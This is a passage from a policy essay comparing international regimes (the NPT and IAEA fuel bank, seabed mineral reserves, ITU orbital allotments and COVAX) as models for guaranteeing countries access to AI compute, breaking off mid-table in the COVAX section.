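If a small country breaks a treaty, the other members can punish it by cutting off its supply of chips. Punishing a leading state is much harder, and may be impossible if AI becomes powerful enough. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario in which the first project to build AGI could disarm other military powers and stop anyone else from catching up. The project might then choose to share power, but nobody could force it to. A government that takes this scenario seriously would see very little chance of receiving the promised access, however generous the treaty.

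Several proposals try to make breaking a promise difficult or expensive. In MacAskill's draft, half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. This would protect founders such as Germany or Japan from the United States, but a country outside the founding group, such as the Solomon Islands, would have no share of the weights.

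Bostrom relies on shared ownership and foreign assets. If wealthy and powerful people in many countries own shares, they have a personal interest in defending property rights. Governments that host the company's data centres could seize them if the United States broke its word. But a seized data centre loses value quickly as its chips age, and may be of little use if the owner can disable the chips remotely.

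Countries in the chip supply chain have more leverage. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that make advanced chips, and Taiwan could withhold the chips. But several of these countries depend on the United States for their defence, which limits their leverage. Belfield doubts that the East Asian allies could do without American protection if the United States threatened to withdraw it.

Intelsat gives some reason for optimism. To get a quick agreement in 1964, the United States promised to renegotiate the terms later, and it did. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the United States' share of the votes at 40%. But American negotiators had expected their country's technological lead to shrink anyway. Forethought points out that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade if it expects its lead in AI to grow.

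States outside the founding group could ask for an escrow of their own. The leading states would deposit money or computing time with a neutral body before the others gave anything up, and a country could draw on the deposit if it did not receive the access it was promised. With a $2 billion deposit, the country in the earlier example would need a 50% chance of delivery to justify signing, down from 60%. With a $6 billion deposit, it could sign without trusting the leading states at all. The neutral body would have to judge which side had broken the agreement, since a country that cheated should not collect. It would also have to keep replacing old chips, or hold enough money to buy computing time at the market price.

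## Nuclear fuel: a treaty right and an emergency reserve

Several of the AI treaty proposals are modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has been in force since 1970 and so offers a long record of how its right to peaceful nuclear energy has worked in practice. The treaty grants that right without specifying quantities, prices or suppliers. Governments later filled a small part of this gap with an emergency uranium reserve in Kazakhstan, which no country appears to have used.

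### The bargain in the treaty's text

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, available on the website of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), has eleven articles. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises under Article II not to acquire nuclear weapons or seek help in making them.

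Under Article III, the non-nuclear-weapon states also accept safeguards: inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. No member may supply nuclear material, or equipment made specially for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state without safeguards. The five nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept these inspections.

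In return, Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits all members to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on nuclear disarmament. Article VI has no deadline, and a government can negotiate for decades without dismantling any warheads.

Restraint is much easier to enforce than disarmament. Inspectors can measure uranium, and the IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where each of the five powers has a veto. A country with a complaint about disarmament can raise it at the treaty's review conferences, usually held every five years. The last three ended without an agreed outcome, most recently on 22 May 2026. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the latest failure on the Iran war and the five powers' resistance to serious talks on disarmament. The conference's president, Do Hung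 Viet of Vietnam, had put forward four drafts and called the failure "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

Some historians doubt that the treaty was a simple exchange. A contributor to H-Diplo/ISSF (2015), a forum for scholars of diplomacy and security, writes that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together against proliferation "not out of any noble goal". If their main aim was to keep other countries from getting the bomb, they had less reason to be generous once those countries had signed.

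A member can leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, in 2003. But threatening to leave is a poor way to get more nuclear fuel, because the ban on unsafeguarded supply also covers non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty.

### What Article IV obliges suppliers to do

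The first paragraph of Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protects the "inalienable right" of all members to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination, as long as they respect the ban on spreading nuclear weapons. This right is a freedom from interference and does not oblige anyone to supply a reactor.

The second paragraph goes further, requiring all members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information". Members able to help must also cooperate in developing nuclear energy, with due consideration for developing areas. A supplier that refused all civilian nuclear trade would struggle to justify that under this wording. But a supplier can choose its customers, charge the market price and decide for itself how much exchange is "possible". A country it turns down isn't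 entitled to any set amount and has no body to appeal to.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has detailed terms for supplying peaceful nuclear explosions, but nothing comparable for reactors or fuel. When the treaty was drafted, some engineers hoped to use such explosions to dig canals and harbours, though nobody ended up wanting them. Article V requires the charge for the explosive devices to be as low as possible and to exclude the cost of research and development. It also provides for an international body to distribute the benefits.

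Article IV does not mention enrichment either, and this omission has caused most of the trouble. Most reactors run on low-enriched uranium (LEU). Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the form that splits most easily, and an enrichment plant raises that share to as much as 5%. With fairly small modifications, the same plant can produce the highly enriched uranium that a bomb needs. Iran and many other countries consider enrichment part of their right to peaceful use. Critics see a loophole that lets a government legally get most of the way to a weapon.

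Suppliers have responded by adding conditions. Most belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common export guidelines. Under these guidelines, reproduced by the Turkish think tank EDAM (2012), suppliers should share enrichment technology only with countries that have full safeguards and either an Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, or an equivalent regional arrangement. The United States also requires a framework agreement, subject to congressional review, before it exports reactors or fuel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2025).

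### Why governments wanted a fuel bank

A country that buys its nuclear fuel abroad depends on a small group of suppliers. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) counted 31 countries with working nuclear power programmes but only 12 that made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. American officials saw this dependence as useful. A 1974 government study listed "dependence on external supply" among the factors that would help Washington keep its influence over foreign nuclear programmes.

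The risk of a political cut-off in fuel supplies gives a country a respectable reason to build its own enrichment plant. In 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, called for a new approach that would assure fuel supplies and so reduce the need for such plants. About 12 proposals followed over the next four years, according to Rauf (2015), who once worked on nuclear verification policy at the IAEA. Most were meant to protect buyers from cut-offs "for reasons other than proliferation concerns" (International Peace Institute, *Nuclear Energy, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament*, 2010). Under those proposals, a supplier could still stop deliveries to a country it suspected of building a bomb.

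Funding for an IAEA fuel bank began in September 2006, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if the IAEA could raise another $100 million. The United States pledged $49.5 million, the European Union up to €25 million, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait $10 million each and Norway $5 million, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Kazakhstan offered a site at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen and charges the IAEA one euro a year in rent.

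The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010, and it was to open by the end of 2014. Just negotiating the terms with Kazakhstan took almost three and a half years. The last of the uranium arrived in December 2019, more than 13 years after Buffett's offer. Jawerth reports in *Fully Stocked and Operational* that the pledges should cover running costs until 2036.

### What the bank holds and who can use it

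The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride in 60 steel cylinders. That is enough for the first full core of a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor, or three reloads of one already in operation. The IAEA says this could power a large city for three years. The commercial market supplies more than 380 reloads a year, so the bank equals less than 1% of annual trade. It could rescue one country in a dispute with its supplier but would make little difference in a worldwide shortage.

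An operator also cannot put the material straight into a reactor. Harvey notes in *From Theory to Reality* that someone must first convert the uranium to another chemical form and shape it into fuel for that particular reactor. A country whose usual fuel-rod maker had stopped delivering would need to find another. Japan proposed in 2006 that the IAEA match buyers with spare capacity at every stage, including fuel fabrication, but the IAEA had not adopted the proposal when Harvey wrote.

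A country has to meet four conditions to draw on the bank:

1. Its nuclear power plant has suffered a disruption in the supply of LEU.
2. It cannot get the uranium on the market, from another government or in any other way.
3. It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA and is complying with it, and the board has no safeguards issue concerning the country under consideration.
4. It has signed a supply agreement and paid the full cost of replacing the uranium.

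The IAEA's director general decides whether a country meets these criteria. A country under investigation is ineligible even before the board reaches a conclusion, although Harvey notes that the 35 board members could reject a spurious accusation by majority vote.

The buyer may use the uranium only at the plant that lost its supply and may not enrich it further or re-export it without the IAEA's agreement. It also takes on legal liability once the cylinders leave the bank. Rauf, who counts all the rules on storage, reprocessing and liability, considers these terms stricter than any national export controls. Harvey calls them very basic because the IAEA does not require a buyer to have an Additional Protocol and lets it have its own enrichment plants.

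A country that buys from the bank pays the market price at the time of supply, so the bank is not a form of aid. When the IAEA agreed to the Russian reserve at Angarsk in 2010, it valued the stock at about $2.1 million a tonne. At that rate, a 30-tonne reload would cost more than $60 million. The price could be much higher in a crisis, when a country would most need the bank.

Some supplier states wanted a say in where the IAEA sent uranium they had supplied. The IAEA's staff rejected this as incompatible with a credible assurance of supply. A supplier with a veto could have cut off a country's normal deliveries and then blocked its emergency fuel.

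The reserve's location leaves some of the same problem, because uranium from Oskemen normally has to cross Russia or China, both major nuclear exporters, to reach a port. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, has agreed to let the IAEA's cargoes through without interference. A country in a serious dispute with Moscow might still prefer to have its uranium shipped through China.

The plant's operator says that nobody has requested fuel since the bank opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. No one has therefore tested how quickly the IAEA would approve a request or whether the transit promises would hold, though the lack of requests does not mean the bank has failed. The first delivery to the bank, from France, took more than four weeks in normal conditions.

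### Angarsk and the British alternative

Russia's reserve at Angarsk in Siberia is larger, at 120 tonnes, and opened nine years earlier. Russia owns it and pays for its upkeep, but the IAEA's director general decides whether to release the uranium, and buyers pay the market price there too, according to the IAEA's *Agreement Signed to Set Up a Low Enriched Uranium Reserve* (2010).

Britain proposed a cheaper safeguard that required no stockpile. The government of a supplier country would promise not to interrupt enrichment services to a particular buyer. The only conditions would be that the buyer comply with its international obligations and the supplier's published export standards. If the IAEA judged that the buyer qualified, the supplier would have to grant the export licence. The IAEA's board approved this "enrichment bond" in March 2011.

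The bond directly addresses the risk that export controls will cut a country off, while a reserve only helps the country cope for a time. The closest equivalent for AI would be an American commitment to license chip sales to any country that a neutral body found eligible. But Harvey warns that no court could punish a supplier that broke the bond. The supplier's government would mainly suffer embarrassment, because the IAEA would already have certified that the buyer had done nothing wrong.

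### Why developing countries distrusted the bank

Many developing countries suspected that fuel guarantees were a first step towards taking away their right to enrich uranium. Once a reliable fuel bank existed, suppliers could tell a country that it did not need its own enrichment plant, and treat any country that built one anyway with suspicion. At the treaty's 2010 review conference, the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 mostly developing countries, rejected "any attempts aimed at discouraging certain peaceful nuclear activities" because of their alleged sensitivity.

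The bank's supporters gave them some grounds for this. According to AsiaNews (2015), former US senator Sam Nunn, who co-chaired the Nuclear Threat Initiative, warned that the danger would pass a "tipping point" if dozens of countries chose to enrich uranium, and presented the bank as an alternative. Russia's commercial enrichment centre at Angarsk, which is separate from the reserve there, serves only countries without enrichment plants.

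Suppliers replied that the bank would add to countries' options without removing any. According to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *IAEA agrees on establishment of int’l nuclear fuel bank* (2010), the American ambassador to the IAEA, Glyn Davies, said the bank would "protect the rights of all states to the peaceful use of nuclear energy". The IAEA likewise says the bank does not affect its members' right to develop their own fuel facilities.

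The suppliers were right on the legal point, partly because the sceptics had bargained well. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement held 14 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board. They and other sceptics made sure that no buyer had to renounce enrichment, and the British bond lost its original requirement for an Additional Protocol. These concessions also suited the suppliers, who wanted as many countries as possible to rely on the market. But a legal right can still become harder to use, and the tighter guidelines on enrichment technology limit new plants far more than the bank does.

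### Whether peaceful sharing spread weapons

The suppliers' caution would be easier to justify if civilian help had led to weapons, but researchers disagree about whether it has. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying research reactors raised the risk. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

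Miller asked more narrowly whether countries with nuclear power programmes were more likely to seek weapons than countries without them. In the raw figures for 1954 to 2000, the answer depends on what counts as the start of a programme.

| Country's situation in a given year | Chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% |
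| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 0.20% |

These percentages come from only about 15 weapons programmes. Just one, Argentina's, began in a country with a working power reactor, and scholars dispute whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb. Richer and more industrialised countries are also more likely to have both reactors and the means to build weapons. When Miller allowed for this, countries with reactors operating or under construction had about 40% higher odds of seeking weapons, a difference that was not statistically significant. Industrial capacity raised the odds about sevenfold. In most other versions of the analysis, nuclear power was associated with slightly lower odds.

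With so few cases, a modest effect could go undetected. But 28 countries had nuclear power programmes and never pursued weapons, so having one often doesn't lead a country to seek weapons. Miller suggests two reasons. Power programmes attract inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, which makes a secret weapons programme easier to discover. They also make a country more vulnerable to sanctions, because it needs imported fuel and parts.

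The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Fuhrmann counted agreements, many with countries that never started building a power reactor, while Miller counted reactors. Training and technology may well help a government that wants a bomb, while dependence on foreign fuel discourages it from trying. On that reading, finished fuel is among the safer things to share. The bank also preserves the threat of sanctions, since a country that violates its safeguards agreement loses access to both the bank and its usual supplier.

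### The complaint that Article IV delivered too little

Only about one in six of the treaty's roughly 190 members produces nuclear power, but that alone does not prove that suppliers broke their promises. More than 20 countries signed cooperation agreements on nuclear power between 1945 and 2003 but did not start building a reactor in those years. They include Bangladesh, Morocco and Peru, as well as Australia, Denmark and New Zealand, which could have afforded one. Reactors cost billions of dollars and need a large electricity grid, and Article IV does not oblige anyone to pay for either.

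The complaint is stronger where a country could pay and a supplier was willing to sell. In the 1970s the United States blocked or restricted planned exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Iran and South Korea had by then joined the treaty and accepted its restraints, but still could not buy everything they wanted. The United States had a serious reason, because these technologies can produce material for bombs. However, in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to allow civilian nuclear trade with India, which had never joined the treaty and had tested nuclear weapons. This gave countries that had renounced nuclear weapons a fair reason to question what they had gained by doing so.

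Access to reactors now depends largely on deals with individual suppliers. China, Russia and the United States are signing agreements to gain market share and widen their spheres of influence, according to the Energy for Growth Hub's *The Global Race for Nuclear Energy Agreements* (2025). A developing country can benefit from this competition if it has a promising market or a useful location. A country with neither gets little help from its formal right, as with the chip deals that followed the American quotas.

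### Continuity for buyers, but not entry

The fuel bank supplies some of what Article IV lacks: a physical stock, a party responsible for releasing it and published criteria. It lets a country that follows the rules and has the money keep a reactor running for a few years while it looks for another supplier. But it reserves no amount for any one country, so a second country in trouble might find the bank empty until the IAEA had bought more.

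The emergency fuel reserve offers nothing to a country without a reactor, which can never meet the first condition because it has no supply to lose. A reserve of machine time would have the same limit. It could help a health ministry whose cloud provider had cut it off in the middle of a contract, but not one that had never been able to afford a contract. Chips also lose their value in storage, unlike uranium.

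## Seabed minerals and satellite orbits: shares reserved for latecomers

Two international regimes, unlike the nuclear fuel bank, reserve resources for countries that can't use them yet. Under the law of the sea, a company that wants to mine certain minerals in the deep ocean has to give up a second site for developing countries. In satellite communications, every country has an orbital position and some radio frequencies reserved for it, even if it can't afford a satellite.

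### Common heritage

Potato-sized lumps called polymetallic nodules, which contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt, lie on the ocean floor more than 4 kilometres down. The best-known field is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone in the Pacific, which is outside any country's waters.

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes this international seabed and its minerals the "common heritage of mankind". The United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area* bars states from claiming sovereignty over any part of the seabed and companies from owning any of it. The rights to the minerals belong to mankind as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority, an organisation of the convention's members, exercises them on mankind's behalf. A company can own the minerals it digs up only if it follows the Authority's rules. The Authority must also share the financial benefits fairly, paying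 particular attention to the needs of developing countries.

### How an applicant divides a site

A rule that let everyone apply would have favoured the few countries with mining technology. The convention therefore created what lawyers call the parallel system. Its steps, set out in the convention's third annex (United Nations, 1982), are as follows:

1. A company with a government sponsor applies for an area large enough for two mines. For nodules, the limit is 150,000 square kilometres, about the size of Bangladesh.
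2. It divides the area into two parts of equal estimated value and gives the Authority all its survey data on both.
3. The Authority chooses which part to keep.
4. Once the company signs a contract for its own part, the other part becomes a reserved area.
5. The Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company, gets the first chance to use the reserved area. If it declines, a developing country or a company sponsored by one can apply.

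This works like two children sharing a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses. An applicant that made one part worse would risk ending up with it. The latecomer also gets survey data that the applicant paid for.

The method works only if both sides can tell what each part is worth. The International Seabed Authority (2024) reports that surveyors sampled the reserved areas at points 10–15 kilometres apart in some places and up to 100 kilometres apart in others. It considers the data too poor to classify the deposits by the mining industry's usual standards.

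For two other types of deposit, sulphides and cobalt-rich crusts, applicants had trouble finding two sites of equal value, so the Authority let them offer a stake in a future joint venture with the Enterprise instead of a site. Every sulphide applicant offered a stake, and only one of the four crust contractors, a Russian ministry, gave up a site.

### Compulsory technology transfer and the 1994 agreement

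A reserved site is of little use to a country that has no way to mine it. The 1982 convention therefore required every contractor to make its mining technology available to the Enterprise on "fair and reasonable commercial terms" if the Enterprise couldn't buy something equivalent on the open market. A contractor could not use technology owned by another firm unless that firm agreed to make it available on the same terms. A developing country that applied for the reserved part of a contractor's site could also demand the contractor's technology on these terms, as long as the Enterprise hadn't already done so.

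Arbitrators could decide whether the contractor's price was fair, and a contractor that broke its promise could face a fine or lose its contract. The duty would last until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. Member states also had to help pay for the Enterprise's first mine. These rules came close to a guarantee, since they specified who would benefit, who had to supply them, and what the penalties were.

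President Reagan announced in 1982 that the United States would not sign the convention, partly because of the technology rule. Other industrial countries also objected to the seabed provisions. In 1994, UN members adopted an agreement that rewrote these provisions before anyone had mined the seabed commercially.

Under the 1994 agreement, the old technology article "shall not apply". The Enterprise and developing countries must now try to get technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they can't, the Authority may ask contractors and their governments to help, but contractors no longer have to promise the technology in advance.

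The agreement also ended members' duty to finance the Enterprise's mine. The Enterprise would have to begin with joint ventures, and the Authority's staff would do its preparatory work until the Enterprise became independent. Under the original convention, the Authority could have taken up to 70% of the most profitable contractors' additional net proceeds. The new agreement replaced those rates with the principle that payments should be similar to those for mining on land.

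Even the reserved sites became less secure. A company that had contributed a site gained the first right to form a joint venture with the Enterprise there. If the Enterprise did not apply to use the site within 15 years, the company could apply for it but had to offer the Enterprise a partnership. The 15 years run from when the site is reserved or when the Enterprise becomes independent, whichever is later.

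According to a U.S. Senate document, the United States signed the new agreement on 29 July 1994, subject to ratification, but it never ratified it. Developing countries had given up the strongest part of the bargain, and the United States, whose objections did most to weaken it, still did not join. They did get a regime that most other industrial countries joined, and by 2024 the Authority had 168 member states plus the European Union.

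### Who took the reserved sites

By 2024, applicants had contributed about 1.39 million square kilometres of nodule fields, an area larger than Peru. Seven exploration contracts had used about 36% of it.

| Sponsor | Year of contract | Reserved area (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| Nauru | 2011 | 74,830 |
| Tonga | 2011 | 74,713 |
| Kiribati | 2012 | 74,990 |
| Singapore | 2015 | 58,280 |
| Cook Islands | 2016 | 71,937 |
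| China | 2017 | 72,745 |
| Jamaica | 2021 | 74,916 |

The Authority gives two figures for the area still available in 2024, 839,218 and 963,119 square kilometres. By either figure, most of the reserve was unused.

China and Singapore qualified as developing countries, and together they hold about a quarter of the allocated area. China Minmetals, a state-owned company, chose eight blocks, some from a site that another Chinese organisation had contributed. A reserve for "developing countries" can therefore go partly to states that need little help. A compute guarantee that used the same category would have the same problem.

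The small island states have sites but lack the money to mine them. Nauru, with about 12,000 people, sponsors a company that is now a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. Under the convention, a company using a reserved area should be "effectively controlled" by a developing state, which is hard to reconcile with foreign ownership. But without a foreign investor, Nauru would probably have left its site unused.

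### American licences outside the regime

No company has yet mined the international seabed commercially. The Authority began work on a mining code in 2014, and Fuatai of RNZ Pacific reports that the code is still unfinished. If a company plans to apply for a mining contract, the 1994 agreement lets its government ask the Authority to complete its rules within two years. Nauru asked in 2021, but the Authority missed the deadline.

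In 2025, The Metals Company (TMC) applied for an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit under the US Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act. The company expected the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to decide by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The Trump administration has been speeding up permits for companies looking for critical minerals in international waters.

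NOAA's certification of TMC's exploration application was the first under the law since Trump took office, and conservation groups challenged it in court in September. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), NOAA had not published studies of the project's effects or evidence that the company met the legal requirements. Several other applications are pending, including one from Deep Sea Minerals Corp. The company says NOAA found its application in "substantial compliance" with the rules, as Schuler (2026) reports in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*.

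The convention does not recognise rights to seabed minerals that a company acquires outside its rules, but the United States is not a member. Nauru is a member but may still benefit if TMC mines under American law. Duncan Currie, a lawyer for the campaign group Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, told Fuatai that Nauru's new contract promises it fixed payments once that mining begins. The contract also gives Nauru an option to buy shares in the company. Nauru could therefore gain while the Authority receives nothing to share with other developing countries.

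### Filing for an orbit, or receiving one

A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth in one day, so it stays above the same spot and a fixed dish can stay pointed at it. Satellites in this geostationary orbit that use the same frequencies can interfere with each other if they are too close together. Van Fossen (1999), in *Globalization, Stateless Capitalism, and the International Political Economy of Tonga's Satellite Venture*, takes the minimum spacing as two degrees, which leaves room for 180 positions, or "slots".

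The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, coordinates the use of orbits and frequencies. The ITU says its constitution requires both efficient use and equitable access. These aims can conflict, because an operator with a satellite ready to launch will use an orbital slot sooner than a country that might want one in 20 years.

For most frequencies, the rule is first come, first served. A government files for a slot, and later applicants have to avoid interfering with its satellites. In 1990 filing cost nothing, and a government did not have to show that it could pay for a satellite. American-owned satellites occupied almost half of the geostationary slots when van Fossen wrote.

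The first-come rule also encourages governments to claim slots for satellites they may never build. *“Paper Satellites” and the Free Use of Outer Space* discusses this practice, including cases involving Tonga and Iran.

The ITU also has plans that reserve a share of certain frequencies for every member state. A 1988 conference created the plan for fixed satellite services, which connect antennas at fixed places on the ground. The ITU says its "national allotments" guarantee every member equitable access to orbits. Separate plans cover satellite broadcasting.

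### What one allotment contains

An allotment in the fixed-satellite plan comes with 800 megahertz of bandwidth in each direction. The ITU gives the frequencies:

| Direction | Frequencies | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite to ground | 4.50–4.80, 10.70–10.95 and 11.20–11.45 gigahertz | 800 megahertz |
| Ground to satellite | 6.725–7.025 and 12.75–13.25 gigahertz | 800 megahertz |

The satellite's beam must cover the country's own territory, and the plan uses standard technical assumptions so that countries get comparable terms. Some allotments are unused, but the ITU still protects them from harmful interference. The plan does not provide a satellite, which could cost more than $100 million even in the 1980s.

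The protection has not always worked. Uganda has a position at 17 degrees east in the broadcasting plan for Africa, Europe, Asia and the Pacific. The ITU measures each country's protection margin in decibels, and a margin of zero or above means that interference is within the planned limits. Uganda's margin was between 3.6 and 8.6 decibels in 2000. By May 2023 it had fallen to about −22 (ITU, 2023). Every 10 decibels is a factor of ten, so Uganda's signal would be about 150 times too weak relative to the interference.

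The ITU attributes this to the growing number of additional satellite systems that relied on "implicit agreement". When a government does not answer a request to coordinate with a new system, the ITU can treat its silence as consent. A small ministry could therefore lose much of the value of its share by not answering these requests. Germany's margin fell by less than 1 decibel over the same period, but wealth did not always protect a country. Belgium's margin fell to below −16 decibels.

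In 2019 the ITU's members created a special procedure for governments whose shares had deteriorated. Of the 55 eligible governments, 45 applied and 41 had obtained new assignments by 2023. Three could not find a suitable position in the part of the orbit open to them. A similar procedure for the fixed-satellite plan helps countries whose needs exceed their original allotment, according to the ITU's *The Fixed-Satellite Service Plan* (2020).

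### Tonga's slots

Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people, gained more from the first-come, first-served rule than from any reserved share. In March 1990 it filed for 16 unoccupied orbital slots, almost 9% of the world total, and planned to lease them to satellite companies.

The idea came from Mats Nilson, an American who had been chief strategic planner at Intelsat and had noticed that the organisation was not claiming slots over the Asia-Pacific. He helped found Tongasat, which became the kingdom's exclusive agent for satellites for 50 years. Nilson and another American each owned 20%. The king's daughter owned 40%, rising to 60% after another Tongan shareholder died. At the expected rent of $2 million a slot, all 16 would have brought in $32 million a year, which Nilson and the king expected to raise government revenue by about a quarter.

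Intelsat and five of its member countries protested that Tonga wanted to hold the slots for speculative profit. In 1991 Tonga agreed to keep six, and it soon added three more. That made it the sixth-largest holder of claims to geostationary slots, after the United States, Britain, the former Soviet Union, China and Japan.

Tongasat leased slots to Rimsat, an Indiana company incorporated in the Caribbean tax haven of Nevis. Rimsat signed a $130 million deal to use seven Russian satellites, which cost less than a third as much as Western ones. In 1993 an old Russian satellite, renamed Tonga Star 1, began commercial service from one of the slots. Van Fossen found that Tongasat's slots gave satellite customers cheaper service and benefited Tonga's ruling elite, but contributed little to the country's development.

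Tonga also had to show that it was using its slots. Satellite Today's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003) reports that Tongasat bought an ageing satellite and moved it to 70 degrees east, and that sceptics could see the satellite as a placeholder to stop the ITU from taking the slot away.

By 2017 Tongasat had lost its exclusive rights, and Tonga's undersea cable carried 60 times as much traffic as its satellite links had at their peak, according to a presentation published by the ITU. But Tonga's ability to file claims remained valuable. In October 2023, Space Intel Report wrote that SpaceX had filed for a network of 29,988 satellites through Tonga.

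### Unused, leased or renegotiated

Many of the reserved shares are unused because they include only part of what a country needs. A country with a seabed site still needs a mining ship, and one with an orbital allotment still needs a satellite.

Leasing solves that problem, but the income depends on who negotiates and who owns the local company. Nauru's government is a party to its contract with TMC, while the Tongan public owned no shares in Tongasat. Guaranteed compute could let small countries rent out hours they don't need, but without published accounts, their citizens might never benefit from the income.

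The history of the seabed rules also suggests when powerful countries are likely to change a bargain. Before the 1994 agreement, industrial countries did not want to join under the old terms, and the other members wanted them in. Commercial mining was still a distant prospect, so profit alone does not explain the agreement. American licensing is a clearer case of a country bypassing the regime as the minerals became more valuable to it.

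### The value of an unused share

Defenders of reserved shares can reply that an unused right may still be valuable. Suppose a hypothetical country has a 20% chance of being able to use an orbital slot in ten years, when the slot would be worth $50 million. At an interest rate of 5%, that chance is worth about $6.1 million today. Without a reservation, the country would lose that value if another operator took the slot permanently.

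Keeping the slot empty also has a cost. If another operator could earn $1 million a year from it for ten years, that income would be worth about $7.7 million today, more than the option itself. Under a ten-year lease, the operator could use the slot now and the country could take it back later, but it would be difficult to make sure that the operator leaves.

A reserved share can also give a country some bargaining power. Companies from rich countries cannot use reserved areas on their own, so TMC had a reason to pay Nauru. That power shrinks if the company can get a licence elsewhere, as TMC is now trying to do.

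### AI as common heritage

Common heritage is broader than the commons that Garrido-Merchán defends for AI, because it gives everyone a claim, including countries that contribute nothing. The free shares in MacAskill's draft treaty for a joint AGI project are closer to common heritage.

Copying the parallel system would be much more demanding. A company that wanted 100,000 chips would have to buy 200,000, split them into two equally good clusters and let an international authority choose one to reserve. A mining applicant gives up a site it never owned, but the AI company would have to buy the second cluster.

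The closest equivalent to the old technology rule would be a duty to license model weights or training methods at a fair price. Industrial countries rejected such a duty for seabed mining equipment, even though contractors would have been paid. The United States and China would have stronger reasons to reject it for frontier AI, which they regard as important to their security.

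## Vaccines: a guaranteed minimum of a manufactured good

Timing matters more for vaccines and AI chips than for seabed deposits or orbital slots. A deposit or slot will still be there if a country takes 20 years to get ready for it, but a vaccine that arrives a year late in a pandemic may be useless to someone who has already caught the disease. Factories can make more vaccines and chips, but expanding production takes time, and the buyers who order first get most of the early output. A few countries do most of the manufacturing, and their governments can block exports, as the United States does with chips.

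During the COVID-19 pandemic, the COVAX scheme tried to get a minimum number of vaccine doses to every participating country, but most doses for poor countries came late. Governments have since been negotiating a firmer promise for the next pandemic, and a Brazilian institute has proposed a similar buyers' pool for compute.

### How COVAX worked

The World Health Organization (WHO), the vaccine alliance Gavi, and CEPI, which funds vaccine development, launched COVAX in April 2020. In the 2009 swine flu pandemic, poor countries had relied on rich countries' surplus doses, which came late. COVAX planned instead to pool money from rich and poor countries and order several vaccines before anyone knew which would work. It had 193 participants, according to *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation for Gavi.

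Donors paid for the doses of 92 low- and middle-income countries, while the other participants paid for their own. Many of the participants that paid for themselves had also signed contracts directly with manufacturers and treated COVAX as insurance in case the vaccines they had chosen failed.

Under WHO rules, COVAX would offer every country enough vaccine for the most vulnerable 20% of its population before giving any country more. Until every country reached that minimum, COVAX would divide each shipment in proportion to population. Suppose one country has 10 million people, another has 100 million, and the vaccine takes two doses. Their minimums are 4 million and 40 million doses. If the first shipment contains only 4.4 million doses, the smaller country gets 400,000 and the larger one 4 million, a tenth of what each is due.

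Staff used an algorithm to divide the doses, and an independent group reviewed the results. But supply was so unpredictable that COVAX held 14 allocation rounds and ran each one differently. Until September 2021, it also ignored vaccines that countries had obtained elsewhere, so a country that had already vaccinated most of its adults had the same claim per person as one that had vaccinated almost nobody.

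Some paying countries could order enough vaccine for up to 50% of their population. Cooper and colleagues report that this option persuaded several influential donors to participate, but that many people considered it unfair.

### Doses promised and delivered

| Date | Ordered or promised | Delivered by COVAX |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 370 million doses under binding contracts, with talks on up to 2 billion for 2021 | None |
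| 7 April 2021 | Over 110 million doses due from one Indian manufacturer before May | 38 million, to 100 countries |
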